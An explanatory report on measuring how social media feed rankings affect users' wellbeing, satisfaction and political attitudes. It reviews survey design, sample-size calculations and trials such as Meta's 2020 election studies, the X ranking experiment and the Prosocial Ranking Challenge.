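Meta's "tracking reach of integrity problems survey" (TRIPS) asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had come across any of a list of problems in the past seven days, including bullying, nudity, misinformation and impersonation. It measures the share of users affected, which can be far higher than the share of views that are harmful. If one view in a thousand is harmful and everyone sees 200 posts a day, about 75% of users will see at least one harmful post in a week, provided the harmful posts are spread evenly.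 If a few users see most of them, the figure will be much lower. Comparing the two measures can help a company tell a widespread problem from a concentrated one.

Survey questions about users' experiences can detect the effects of product changes. In 2020, Instagram compared users who had received its recent changes with a holdout group that hadn't. Both groups were equally likely to report bullying, but users who had received the changes described it as less severe. Measuring only whether users had experienced bullying would have shown no benefit.

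Some results of such surveys follow almost automatically from the change being tested. A company that demotes posts flagged by its nudity classifier should expect fewer people to report seeing nudity. That drop confirms that the filter works, but not that users like it.

### Why broad questions rarely move

In 2018, Facebook made one of the largest changes in its feed's history, reorganising the ranking around "meaningful social interactions", a weighted count of comments and similar exchanges. In a holdout test that year, the new ranking increased the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. However, a 2019 document found that changes this large had no significant effect, or a barely significant one, on users' satisfaction with the feed, its relevance, or whether it showed people important to them.

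In another 2018 survey, Facebook asked 100,000 people about their general wellbeing and found no difference between those who had the new ranking and a six-month holdout group. If the two groups were about equal in size, a survey this large could reliably detect an average effect of about 0.02 standard deviations, so a much larger average effect is unlikely. Some users could still have been affected more. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an average change of 1% may be a 10% change for a tenth of users.

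This test randomised viewers, so like others of its kind it could not detect changes in what people post. Iyer recalled publishers telling Meta that its incentives led them to publish things they weren't proud of, and people in a holdout group would see those posts too.

Instagram's trial of hidden like counts is the clearest example of how narrow and broad questions can give different results. The company tested whether hiding the counts would make people compare themselves less with others. Reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general wellbeing did not measurably change.

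Both results could be correct even if comparison seriously harms some people. Suppose 20% of users report comparison, and it lowers their wellbeing by 0.5 SD. A 2% fall would reduce that share to 19.6%, so 0.4% of all users would be better off. Average wellbeing would rise by 0.004 × 0.5 = 0.002 SD. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, Instagram would need about 160,000 answers per group to detect the fall in comparison and 4 million to detect the rise in wellbeing.

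One platform at the workshop summed up its experience as "a narrow scope works". A platform can reduce how often strangers send unwanted messages to teenagers, but improving teenagers' general wellbeing is much harder because it also depends on school, family and health. Another platform had sometimes changed broad measures. It recommended testing large changes to the ranking and asking people about their last session, as a middle ground between asking about one post and asking about life in general.

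Narrow survey questions can only detect harms that a company already suspects. Negative comparison could fall while another harm that the survey doesn't cover rises.

### How widely companies use surveys

Many recommender systems still don't use surveys, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, partly because surveys need careful design and too many questions annoy users. Pinterest is one of the companies that do. It asks people whether its recommendations are inspiring and relevant, and uses their answers to evaluate new models before launch.

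Other teams use surveys to find a problem, then judge the fix by users' behavior. For *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 10,000 people in two rounds about items they had clicked on without being sure they wanted them. Many described continuing with something they didn't want and feeling frustrated afterwards. The researchers then changed a video platform's model so that it no longer treated such viewing as a sign of interest. In the online test, next-day retention rose by up to 0.67%. This is good evidence that the change was worthwhile for the platform, but only indirect evidence that people felt less frustrated.

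*Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes collaborations between platforms and academics as rare, and gives Meta's studies of the 2020 US election as the most notable example. Another collaboration with Meta could provide more direct evidence about rankings that use people's opinions. In WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, researchers describe working with Meta employees and several universities, including Toronto, Berkeley and MIT, on an experimental feed that responds to users' feedback over several months. Only people who opt in get the new ranking, so they may care more about their feeds than most users do. As of December 2026, the group does not appear to have published any results.

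## Measuring effects on wellbeing

Facebook's 2018 survey of 100,000 people found no effect of its new ranking on general wellbeing. This result could mean that the ranking did no harm, or that the survey could not have detected the harm. Which is more likely depends on what questions people answered, how many people answered them, and how large an effect a change in ranking could plausibly have.

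### What the surveys ask

Researchers mostly measure wellbeing with short standard questionnaires. The GAD-7 lists seven symptoms of anxiety, such as feeling nervous or having trouble relaxing. People say how often they had each one in the past two weeks, from "not at all" (0 points) to "nearly every day" (3 points), so totals run from 0 to 21. The PHQ-8 covers eight symptoms of depression, including poor sleep and feeling like a failure. It is scored the same way, with totals from 0 to 24. Other surveys measure how satisfied people are with their lives, how lonely they feel, or how much of the past four weeks they felt happy. Researchers often average several answers into one index and express effects on it in standard deviations.

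Surveys of product satisfaction measure how people feel about the service rather than their wellbeing, as when YouTube asks people to rate their experience that day. Someone can enjoy an app that makes them more anxious, especially if they don't connect the anxiety to the app. The two kinds of survey can also cover different periods. A wellbeing questionnaire about the past two weeks, sent one week after a change, partly measures the week before the change.

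### What happens when people give up Facebook or Instagram

Trials that paid people to leave a platform give a rough idea of how large an effect to expect. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) recruited 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections and asked what they would have to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Among the 61% who wanted less than $102, the researchers paid a random group to deactivate, and more than 90% of that group complied. Leaving freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent watching television alone or seeing friends and family. An index of wellbeing that included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety improved by 0.09 standard deviations.

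About 80% of the people who stayed off Facebook for four weeks agreed that it had been good for them, and several weeks later they were using the app 22% less than the control group. But the median user had wanted about $100 to stay off for four weeks, and doing so reduced the amount people wanted for another four weeks by at most 14%. A company could therefore find that people value its service highly even though the service slightly lowers their wellbeing.

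Before the 2020 election, academics and Meta employees ran a much larger version, which Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. A random 27% could earn $150 by staying off the platform for six weeks, and the rest could earn $25 by staying off for only the first week. Because everybody deactivated for a while, both groups knew what kind of study they were in, which made it less likely that one group would report feeling better just to please the researchers.

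The extra five weeks away improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Facebook effect would move the median user to about the 52nd percentile. The Instagram result is less certain because it no longer met the researchers' threshold for significance once they adjusted for the study's 61 outcomes. Phone tracking showed that about three quarters of the time people saved on Facebook, and all of the time they saved on Instagram, went to other apps, so the trial mostly compared these platforms with other phone use rather than with time offline.

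If leaving Facebook altogether improves wellbeing by 0.06 SD, most changes to its ranking will probably have a smaller effect. A new ranking that was a fifth as effective would improve wellbeing by 0.012 SD.

The effect of leaving is not a strict limit on the effect of a ranking change, because people who leave lose the benefits of the service along with the harms. Suppose upsetting posts lower users' wellbeing by 0.20 SD and contact with friends raises it by 0.14 SD. Leaving then raises wellbeing by 0.06 SD, but a ranking that removed half the harm and kept all the contact would raise it by 0.10 SD. A ranking change could also make the feed much worse. In addition, the participants left while most of their friends stayed, whereas a ranking launched to everyone can also change what friends post.

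### How many answers a trial needs

Effects this small require large samples. The rule of thumb for clicks given earlier also works for surveys. With a slightly more exact constant, it is:

users per group = 15.7 / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The constant is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, and the extra 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of being significant. The factor of 2 is needed because chance affects the averages of both groups.

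The table applies the formula to three effects. The middle one is a little under half the effect of leaving Facebook.

| Effect | Answers per group | Invitations per group if 2% answer | Answers per group with a baseline survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 SD | 6,300 | 314,000 | 2,300 |
| 0.027 SD | 21,500 | 1.1 million | 7,800 |
| 0.01 SD | 157,000 | 7.9 million | 56,500 |

At a response rate of 2%, a company has to send 50 invitations for every answer. It can reduce the number of answers it needs by also surveying the same people before the change. Wellbeing differs a lot between people but usually changes little within a few weeks, so a person's first answer predicts much of their second. If the two answers have a correlation of r, the first leaves 1 − r² of the variation in the second unexplained. With a correlation of 0.8, that is 36%, so the company needs 64% fewer answers.

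The saving shrinks if many people skip the second survey. If fewer than 36% of those who answered the first also answer the second, the company would need to send fewer invitations without the baseline.

Paying people helps with this. The 2020 trial paid at least $5 for the baseline survey and $20 for the final one. At those rates, paying two groups of 56,500 people would cost about $2.8 million. Meta could easily afford that for an important change, but no company would spend it on each of the thousands of tests it runs a year.

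A wellbeing survey is more useful in a long holdout than in a test of a single change. Detecting a change that lowers wellbeing by 0.001 SD would take 15.7 million answers per group. But if a company launched fifty such changes and their effects added up, users would end up 0.05 SD worse off than the holdout group, and detecting that would take only 6,300 answers per group. The company would then know that its changes had lowered wellbeing, but not which ones were responsible.

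Comparing heavy users with light users is much cheaper than running a trial, but it can't replace one. When Allcott and colleagues tried such methods on their own data, the results were off in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

### Who answers

Even a very large survey can mislead if the new ranking changes who answers it. Suppose 20% of users are struggling, with wellbeing 1 SD below average, and the other 80% are 0.25 SD above average. Under the old ranking, 2% of each group answer the survey. The new ranking affects nobody's wellbeing, but it keeps struggling users on the app for longer, so 2.2% of them see the survey and answer. Their share of the answers rises from 20% to 21.6%, and average wellbeing seems to fall by 0.02 SD. With 40,000 answers under each ranking, the company would probably report a harm that had not happened. If the new ranking instead drove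 struggling users away, average wellbeing would seem to rise.

The best protection is to choose the participants before the change and survey them afterwards, even if they have stopped using the app. In the 2018 trial, fewer than 2% of participants missed the final survey. In the 2020 trial, 10% of the Facebook sample and 13% of the Instagram sample missed it. People in the six-week group were about two percentage points more likely to finish than the others.

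A gap of two points matters when the effect is so small. If the extra finishers had all been among the happiest people in their group, they would have raised its average by about 0.05 SD, nearly the whole Facebook effect. Allcott and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, the improvement for Facebook would remain above zero, but the one for Instagram could disappear.

Even in a trial with good follow-up, the participants can differ from typical users. Meta invited 10.6 million people to the Facebook trial, and about 0.2% ended up in the main sample. The researchers weighted the sample to resemble Facebook's users in race, education, political party and use of the platform, but weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences. For instance, people who rely on Facebook for company may have refused to leave it for $25 a week, and leaving might have made them feel worse.

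### Harm to a small group

A small average loss in wellbeing can include a large loss for a few users. For example, an average loss of 0.01 SD could consist of a loss of 0.5 SD for 2% of users and no effect on anyone else, since 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. A loss of 0.5 SD is nearly twice the average benefit (0.27 SD) of the psychological treatments that Allcott and colleagues use as a comparison. On a service with 100 million users, two million people would have a loss of that size.

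To detect this harm in the overall average, the company would need 157,000 answers per group. If it could identify the vulnerable 2% beforehand and survey only them, it would need about 63 per group (15.7 / 0.5²).

No company can identify them that precisely, but a rough guess still helps a lot. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which may be fine for most people but not for someone with an eating disorder. Suppose one in five people who watch many diet videos is vulnerable. The average effect among all these viewers is then 0.1 SD, and a trial needs about 1,570 answers per group.

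The company has to choose these people by what they watched before the test. If it chooses them by what they watched during the test, the new ranking will have influenced who is included, and the two groups will no longer be comparable. It should also test only a few subgroups, named in advance. If a change has no effect in any of twenty subgroups, on average one will still show a significant effect by chance.

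In the 2020 Instagram trial, women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 SD, while men of that age and older people of both sexes improved by less than half as much. This fits the common worry about Instagram and young women, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and the differences between the groups were not quite significant (p = 0.062). If the effect on young women is really that large, a new trial with about 1,300 young women per group could confirm it.

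### Hiding toxic posts

Toxic posts are a plausible reason that people feel worse after using social media. In a two-wave trial in 2024 and 2025, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested the effects of hiding them. Participants installed a browser extension that scored posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit with Perspective, software from Google's Jigsaw group that predicts what share of readers would call a text toxic. For a random 60% of participants, the extension hid everything with a score above 0.33. Half of the remaining participants saw everything, and the other half had posts hidden at random. The filter cut the toxic share of what people saw from 7.75% to 0.05%.

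After six weeks, people with the filter scored 0.7 points higher on the GAD-7 anxiety scale and 0.9 points higher on the PHQ-8 depression scale than they would have without it. The filter raised the share with at least moderate anxiety or depression by 12 percentage points; the share in the control group was about 32%. A team that measured only exposure to toxic content would have judged the filter a success and missed these increases.

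The cleaner feed did not change people's beliefs about how common discrimination is or how much strangers give to charity, although the researchers had thought it might give people a kinder view of the world. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, but only about 170 people answered the loneliness questions both before the trial and at six weeks. The researchers had added these questions after the first wave of results showed an unexpected harm.

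The effect on anxiety and depression was larger for people who saw more posts from friends and acquaintances, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where users tend to follow topics rather than people. This supports the idea that the filter cut people off from others they cared about. The comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because people with different feeds also differ in other ways.

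The main result is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers compared each person's change from the baseline survey and found an effect of 0.15 SD (p = 0.003), though a simple comparison of the two groups' final scores would have been borderline. The preregistered analysis gave 0.12 to 0.14 SD, depending on whether it included people who never used the extension.

The size of the effect is harder to believe. The estimated harm from hiding about 8% of posts and comments, only on desktop computers, was two and a half times the estimated benefit of five weeks without Facebook. The trial was also small. The researchers had hoped to enroll about 2,578 people but got 1,394, about half of whom completed the six-week survey. With 664 people in the main analysis, the trial had at least an 80% chance of detecting only effects of 0.14 SD or more. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, the trial would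 find a significant harm about one time in six, and the estimate would then be at least twice the true size. Allowing for the margin of error, the estimate ranges from 0.05 to 0.25 SD, and the lower half of that range seems more plausible.

The trial also measured only the people whose feeds the extension filtered. A filter across a whole platform might spare the targets of abuse a great deal of distress, and none of that would appear in these results. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest changing moderation rather than giving it up, by putting a warning on toxic posts so that people can decide whether to look, and by being more lenient with posts from friends.

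The researchers could not study how the filter affected use, because they had no record of what participants did before it started. For that, they rely on the earlier trial, which tracked people for two weeks before hiding anything. That trial had 742 participants, according to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), an article by one of the researchers. Participants with the filter used the three treated sites less and spent about 2.4 minutes a day more on other, less toxic social media. Their time on more toxic social media did not increase.

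Cunningham found the fall in Facebook consumption in the 2023 version of that trial odd. It would mean that for each post hidden, users viewed nearly two fewer other posts. He also thought the effects looked very weak when plotted over time. The low and similar dropout rates in the 2025 version largely resolve his concern about who had left the trial, but they don't explain why hiding so little content would reduce consumption so much.

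If both trials found the correct direction of the effects, hiding toxic posts lowers engagement and makes the people who would have seen those posts feel worse. A company that added its users' wellbeing to its launch criteria would then have another reason to reject the filter, unless it also counted the benefit to the targets of abuse.

### When a trial finds nothing

The margin of error shows whether a trial that found no effect was too small to detect one. In the seven earlier deactivation trials that Allcott and colleagues reviewed, the margin averaged about ±0.14 SD, so a typical trial could not have distinguished the 0.06 SD effect of leaving Facebook from zero. The smallest estimate, 0.02 SD, came from a trial with 151 people, and that result would also have been compatible with an effect several times larger.

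Facebook's survey of 100,000 people was much more precise. It could detect an average effect one third as large as the effect of leaving Facebook, but it would probably have missed a 0.5 SD loss in wellbeing among 2% of users.

To show that a change is safe, a company should decide beforehand how much average harm would matter, say 0.02 SD, and check that the whole margin of error lies within that limit. This takes more people than looking for harm. If the true effect is zero, a trial needs about 21 / 0.02² = 52,500 answers per group for an 80% chance of passing, compared with about 39,000 to detect a harm of 0.02 SD.

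A trial can also find no effect because its questions are too broad, as when Instagram hid like counts. But narrow questions miss harms that nobody has thought of. For example, nobody designing a toxicity filter would have started by asking whether it made people lonely. It therefore makes sense to ask a few narrow questions about suspected harms and include a broad questionnaire in case there are others.

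Slow effects are the hardest problem to solve with a bigger sample. Suppose a ranking lowers wellbeing by 0.10 SD over two years, at a steady rate. After six weeks the loss is just under 0.006 SD, and a trial would need about 470,000 answers per group to detect it. After a year the loss is 0.05 SD, and 6,300 answers per group would be enough. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people for six months, far longer than most trials last. In this example the loss after six months would be 0.025 SD, still too small for a trial of that size to detect reliably.

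Effects can also fade as people get used to a change. In the toxicity trial, symptoms were 0.17 SD higher at six weeks and 0.13 SD higher at twelve, but so few people answered the later survey that the difference could easily be due to chance.

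## Independent trials that measured political attitudes

Companies rarely publish tests of how their ranking affects users' political attitudes. Most of the evidence comes from academics, who have either worked with a platform or changed people's feeds from outside. They usually measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

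The standard question is a "feeling thermometer". *Dependent Variables*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's plan for one of these trials, uses a version in which people rate the members of each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50. The average gap among Americans rose from about 25 in 1978 to roughly 50 in 2020, according to Cunningham (2023), who analysed Meta's election trials. That rise was 1.1 times the standard deviation of answers in 1978.

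### Meta's trials during the 2020 election

The project that paid people to leave Facebook and Instagram in 2020 also changed the feeds of people who stayed. Nearly 200,000 users accepted an invitation in their feeds to take part, according to Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*. Three of the trials ran from 24 September to 23 December. In one, Guess and colleagues gave people a chronological feed on Facebook or Instagram. In another, they removed reshared posts from the Facebook feed. In the third, Nyhan and colleagues moved down posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Those sources supplied about half of what Americans saw on Facebook.

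The chronological feed cut time spent by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. It also showed people more posts from "untrustworthy" sources, meaning those that had repeatedly posted falsehoods. Their share was 40.9% lower in the ranked Facebook feed than in the chronological one, according to a figure quoted in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024). These sources made up about 3% of the ranked feed, so they must have made up about 5% of the chronological one.

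Yet none of the three changes moved affective polarization by as much as 0.03 SD, with a margin of error of about ±0.03. The trials also found no significant effect on opinions about issues, belief in the election's legitimacy or reported turnout. Removing reshares lowered people's knowledge of the news by 0.07 SD.

A team looking only at engagement would have kept the ranking, and the figures for untrustworthy content would have supported that decision. The attitude surveys gave no reason to reverse it. CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) reported that the changes "did not sway political attitudes".

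Cunningham criticises summaries like this for leaving out how large an effect the trials could have missed. The surveys measured polarization after an average of about a month and a half of treatment. The trials changed each participant's exposure to political content by about 15%, while their friends and family kept their ordinary feeds. His rough guess is that social media's total effect on polarization could be 10 or 20 times what such a trial would measure. An effect of 0.03 SD, multiplied by 20, would be 0.6 SD, more than half of the rise in polarization since 1978.

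He nevertheless doubts that social media caused most of that rise. Polarization had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it grew fastest among the groups least likely to be online. Other countries don't show the same trend. The trials are weaker grounds for doubt because they were too short and too narrow to settle the question.

The project's most recent trial, published in July 2026, removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of half of its nearly 16,000 volunteers for three months. This cut their exposure to such posts by about 70%. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary by the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, describes the design. None of the ten outcomes changed on either platform, including polarization and belief in false claims.

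The software removed only posts from sources that Meta's fact-checkers had flagged at least twice. Rizoiu cites an estimate that unflagged misleading content about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of the content that fact-checkers flagged. For a typical Facebook user, the change affected about 3 of the 250 posts seen each day. It was much larger for the most exposed 2.5% of users, for whom these sources supplied about 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups. The trial found no effect among heavy consumers either, but the estimates for them were less precise because the group was smaller.

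### The dispute over emergency changes

Facebook was not using its ordinary ranking during these trials. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed, many intended to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Bagchi and colleagues argued in a letter to *Science* that readers could therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual ranking protects people from misinformation.

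Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect of the changes using a separate dataset from Meta that counts views of news links. The share of views that went to untrustworthy sites was about 24% lower between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. That period included 51 of the trial's 91 days.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose untrustworthy content made up 5% of the chronological feed and 2.95% of the ranked one, which is 41% less. If emergency changes cut the ranked feed's share by 24% on 51 of the 91 days, they lowered its average by about 13%. Without them, the share would have been about 3.4%, or about a third below the chronological feed's. If the changes had cut the share by 24% on all 91 days, it would have been 3.9% without them, or 22% below. In both cases, the ranking would still have reduced exposure, but by clearly less than the paper reported.

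The calculation mixes two definitions of "untrustworthy", one based on fact-checks of individual sources and the other on ratings of news sites. The timing is also uncertain. A leaked memo from the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 describes 12 of the 63 measures. *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures* (Jackson, 2024), written by one of the memo's authors, summarises them. In one, Facebook pushed down posts that its software classified as likely hate speech or incitement, in proportion to the estimated likelihood. In another, it pushed down posts with keywords linked to claims of voter fraud.

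Meta ended the voter-fraud measure on 30 November and the hate-speech measure in early December, then temporarily restored both after 6 January. But the drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured continued without an obvious break until March. This may be because Meta kept other measures, such as demoting videos from low-quality news publishers and not recommending groups less than 21 days old. Something besides the emergency changes may also have contributed.

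The researchers stood by their methods and results. According to Jackson, they also said they had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. In their paper, they had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. This caveat was fair, but readers who didn't know about the emergency changes could not tell how much it mattered.

The changes also affect how to interpret the trial that removed untrustworthy sources, because its control group already saw less from such sources than usual and the researchers had less to remove. The lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over their text, but they depended on Meta's systems for every measurement. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission".

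### Switching X's ranking on and off

In 2023, users of X could choose between the ranked "For You" feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this option to run a trial without the company's cooperation. They recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the trial, about 85% reported that they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

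The researchers could study switches in both directions. About half of the 1,206 participants who had been using the chronological feed switched to the ranked one, and about half of the 3,759 who had been using the ranked feed switched to the chronological one. The table compares people who switched with similar people who kept their original feed.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
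|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 SD | +0.04 SD (not significant) |
| Belief that criminal investigations of Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 SD | +0.01 SD (not significant) |
| All these opinions combined | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |

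Of the people who switched to the ranked feed, 25% considered the investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions hardly changed.

Switching the ranking on increased engagement. It also changed people's opinions about specific policies and current events, but not their feelings about the two parties. A company that measured only engagement and affective polarization would therefore have missed the change in opinions.

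Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that some participants would see in the ranked feed and in the chronological one. Posts averaged 13,212 likes in the ranked feed and 2,781 in the chronological one. News organisations supplied 11% of ranked posts and 27% of chronological posts, while political activists supplied 27% and 22%. Ranking raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1%, and that of liberal posts only from 32% to 33%.

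The researchers attribute the difference between switching the ranked feed on and switching it off to the accounts people follow while using it. The ranked feed introduces people to conservative activists, and some people follow them. A chronological feed shows posts from every account a user follows, so these people still see the activists' posts after turning the ranking off. People who have used the ranked feed for years have already built up their list of accounts, and switching feeds doesn't change that list.

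The data support several steps of this explanation. People who switched the ranking on followed more conservative activists than those who stayed on the chronological feed. At the end of the trial, the researchers looked at what both groups would see in a chronological feed. Conservative accounts supplied about 60% more of the posts for those who had used the ranking. People who switched the ranking off did not unfollow such accounts.

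But nobody in the trial switched the ranking on and then off again, so Gauthier and colleagues did not observe the whole sequence in the same people. New follows also seem too rare to explain the full change in opinion. At the end of the trial, 11.7% of those who had switched to ranking followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had not. The posts in the ranked feed probably changed some minds directly, and those new opinions may last on their own.

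Differences between the two groups of users might also explain the difference in effects. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such characteristics did not remove the difference in effects, but people who change a default setting may still respond differently to what they read. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the estimate for switching the ranking off has a margin of error of about ±0.04 SD, which rules out a reversal of 0.12 SD.

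If the explanation is right, Meta's chronological trial could not have shown the effects of years of ranking, because its participants kept the friends and pages they had collected during those years. Twitter's long-running holdout group, whose members had never had a ranked timeline, would have been better suited to measuring those effects.

Gauthier and colleagues also cite the 2018 trial that paid people to leave Facebook as evidence that removing people from such content altogether does reduce polarization. On Cunningham's reading, the trial is weaker support for this claim. Its polarization index fell by 0.16 SD, but the largest contribution came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Without that question, the effect is half as large and no longer statistically significant. The trial's two measures of affective polarization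 did not change significantly either.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

A chronological feed changes many things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only the position of one kind of post in the X feed. *Science* published the study in 2025.

A browser extension sent each participant's "For You" feed to a server, where a language model checked every political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party or support for political violence. Posts with at least four of these features counted as polarizing and made up about a tenth of what people saw. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved polarizing posts far down the feed. In a separate experiment, with 529 people, it inserted extra polarizing posts that matched the user's politics. Each experiment had its own control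 group.

The trial lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, with the first three left unchanged as a baseline. In the survey after the trial, people who had seen fewer polarizing posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, on a 100-degree scale. People who had seen more rated it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs did. Both results were only just statistically significant, but they came from separate groups and went in opposite directions, as one would expect if the posts caused the change. Short surveys inside the feed gave similar results and also recorded changes in anger and sadness, which had disappeared by the final survey.

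Neither experiment found a significant change in reposts, favorites, sessions or time spent. The estimates themselves were large, however:

| | Reposts, control → treated | Favorites, control → treated |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer polarizing posts | 0.74% → 0.46% | 4.96% → 4.15% |
| More polarizing posts | 0.52% → 1.07% | 4.48% → 5.46% |

A real 16% fall in favorites, as in the first row, would alarm any company that bases launch decisions on changes of tenths of a percent. The trial had a few hundred people per group, too few to distinguish a fall of that size from chance. Piccardi and colleagues suggest that any true effect on engagement is probably small, but their data don't establish this. A platform could measure the effect with an ordinary A/B test.

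Another trial, on the social network Bluesky, measured how hostile people thought others were. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) describes how William Brady and colleagues randomly gave 2,000 users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed was chronological, and one ranked posts by engagement. The third reduced the reach of the few accounts that engagement-based ranking amplifies most, regardless of what they posted. People with the engagement-based feed overestimated how much the users around them disliked the other party. Compared with this group, people with the third feed saw fewer toxic and political posts and enjoyed Bluesky more.

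### Five rankings over six months

The largest independent trial so far, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested rankings that other researchers had proposed in a competition, along with two that the organisers chose. From September 2024 to February 2025, an extension changed what participants saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. Each participant got either the platforms' own rankings or one of five alternatives:

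- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments with features such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same and also moved down insults, outrage and attacks on groups.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced political posts with ones in which liberals took typically conservative positions, or the reverse.
- Diverse Approval replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
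- Add News inserted posts from 95 credible news sources with different political leanings, up to 15% of the feed.

Averaged over the five, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD. The thermometer gap narrowed by 1.5 points because people felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. The American gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so this equals two and a half years of growth. General trust in other people rose slightly. Support for partisan violence, empathy with the other party and wellbeing did not measurably change. Neither did knowledge of the news, which Add News was designed to improve.

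Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. If each company had judged the change by time spent, Facebook and Reddit would have rejected it and X would have launched it. The title of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge organisers' summary of the results, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, fits X better than the other two sites. The result for X shows that changing a platform's existing ranking can increase use and reduce hostility together. The organisers don't know why the platforms differed.

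#### Dropout, phones and pooling

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, the researchers analysed the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and answered at least one survey. The initial survey drew 16,823 responses, but the one just before the election drew 5,700 and the one before the inauguration in January drew 3,739. The evidence on attitudes therefore comes from far fewer people than installed the extension.

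Dropout rates were similar across the groups, and the researchers found no significant differences between those who left and those who stayed. They compared changes in each person's answers, so the results would not be biased if the people who left had been more polarized from the start, but they would be if a ranking drove away people who were about to become more hostile during the campaign. For example, if a group lost an extra 6% of its members, and those people's polarization would have risen by 0.5 SD, the average among the rest would be about 0.03 SD lower. The researchers would probably have noticed such a gap in dropout rates, but they could have missed a difference in who left if the rates were equal.

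The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. If a participant did a third of their scrolling on a computer, the new ranking affected only a third of what they saw. The effect on attitudes might be larger if the ranking covered phones too. The figures for active time also cover only computers, so participants who spent less time on Facebook there may have made up some of it on their phones.

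The researchers had committed in advance to averaging the effects of the five rankings. This made a small shared effect easier to detect, but the 0.027 SD average is not the effect of any single ranking that a company could launch. Individually, only "Add News" (−0.044 SD) and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" (−0.042 SD) had significant effects on polarization. The other three estimates were also negative, and the trial was too small to establish which ranking worked best.

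An effect of 0.027 SD does not contradict Meta's trials either, because they had a margin of error of about ±0.03 SD and could easily have missed it. The difference in results therefore doesn't require another explanation, but the Challenge's organisers think it arose mainly because the trials tested different changes. That is plausible, since the Challenge's rankings selected posts for their tone or appeal to both sides, while Meta's trials changed the order or source of posts.

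#### Less hostility, worse experiences

Participants in the trial also answered four questions about their past two weeks on each platform: whether they had felt a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, and seen content they considered bad for the world. An index of the answers worsened by 0.038 SD. The statistical evidence for this decline (p < 0.01) is at least as strong as that for the fall in polarization (p < 0.05).

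Most of the decline came from Add News, at −0.068 SD, and Challenging Stereotypes, at −0.064 SD. The organisers suggest that news about the other side may be unpleasant to read even when it softens people's views. Both rankings also inserted posts from accounts that people did not follow, and these may have displaced posts that people valued. A company would normally test rankings on users and improve them beforehand, but the organisers had not done this.

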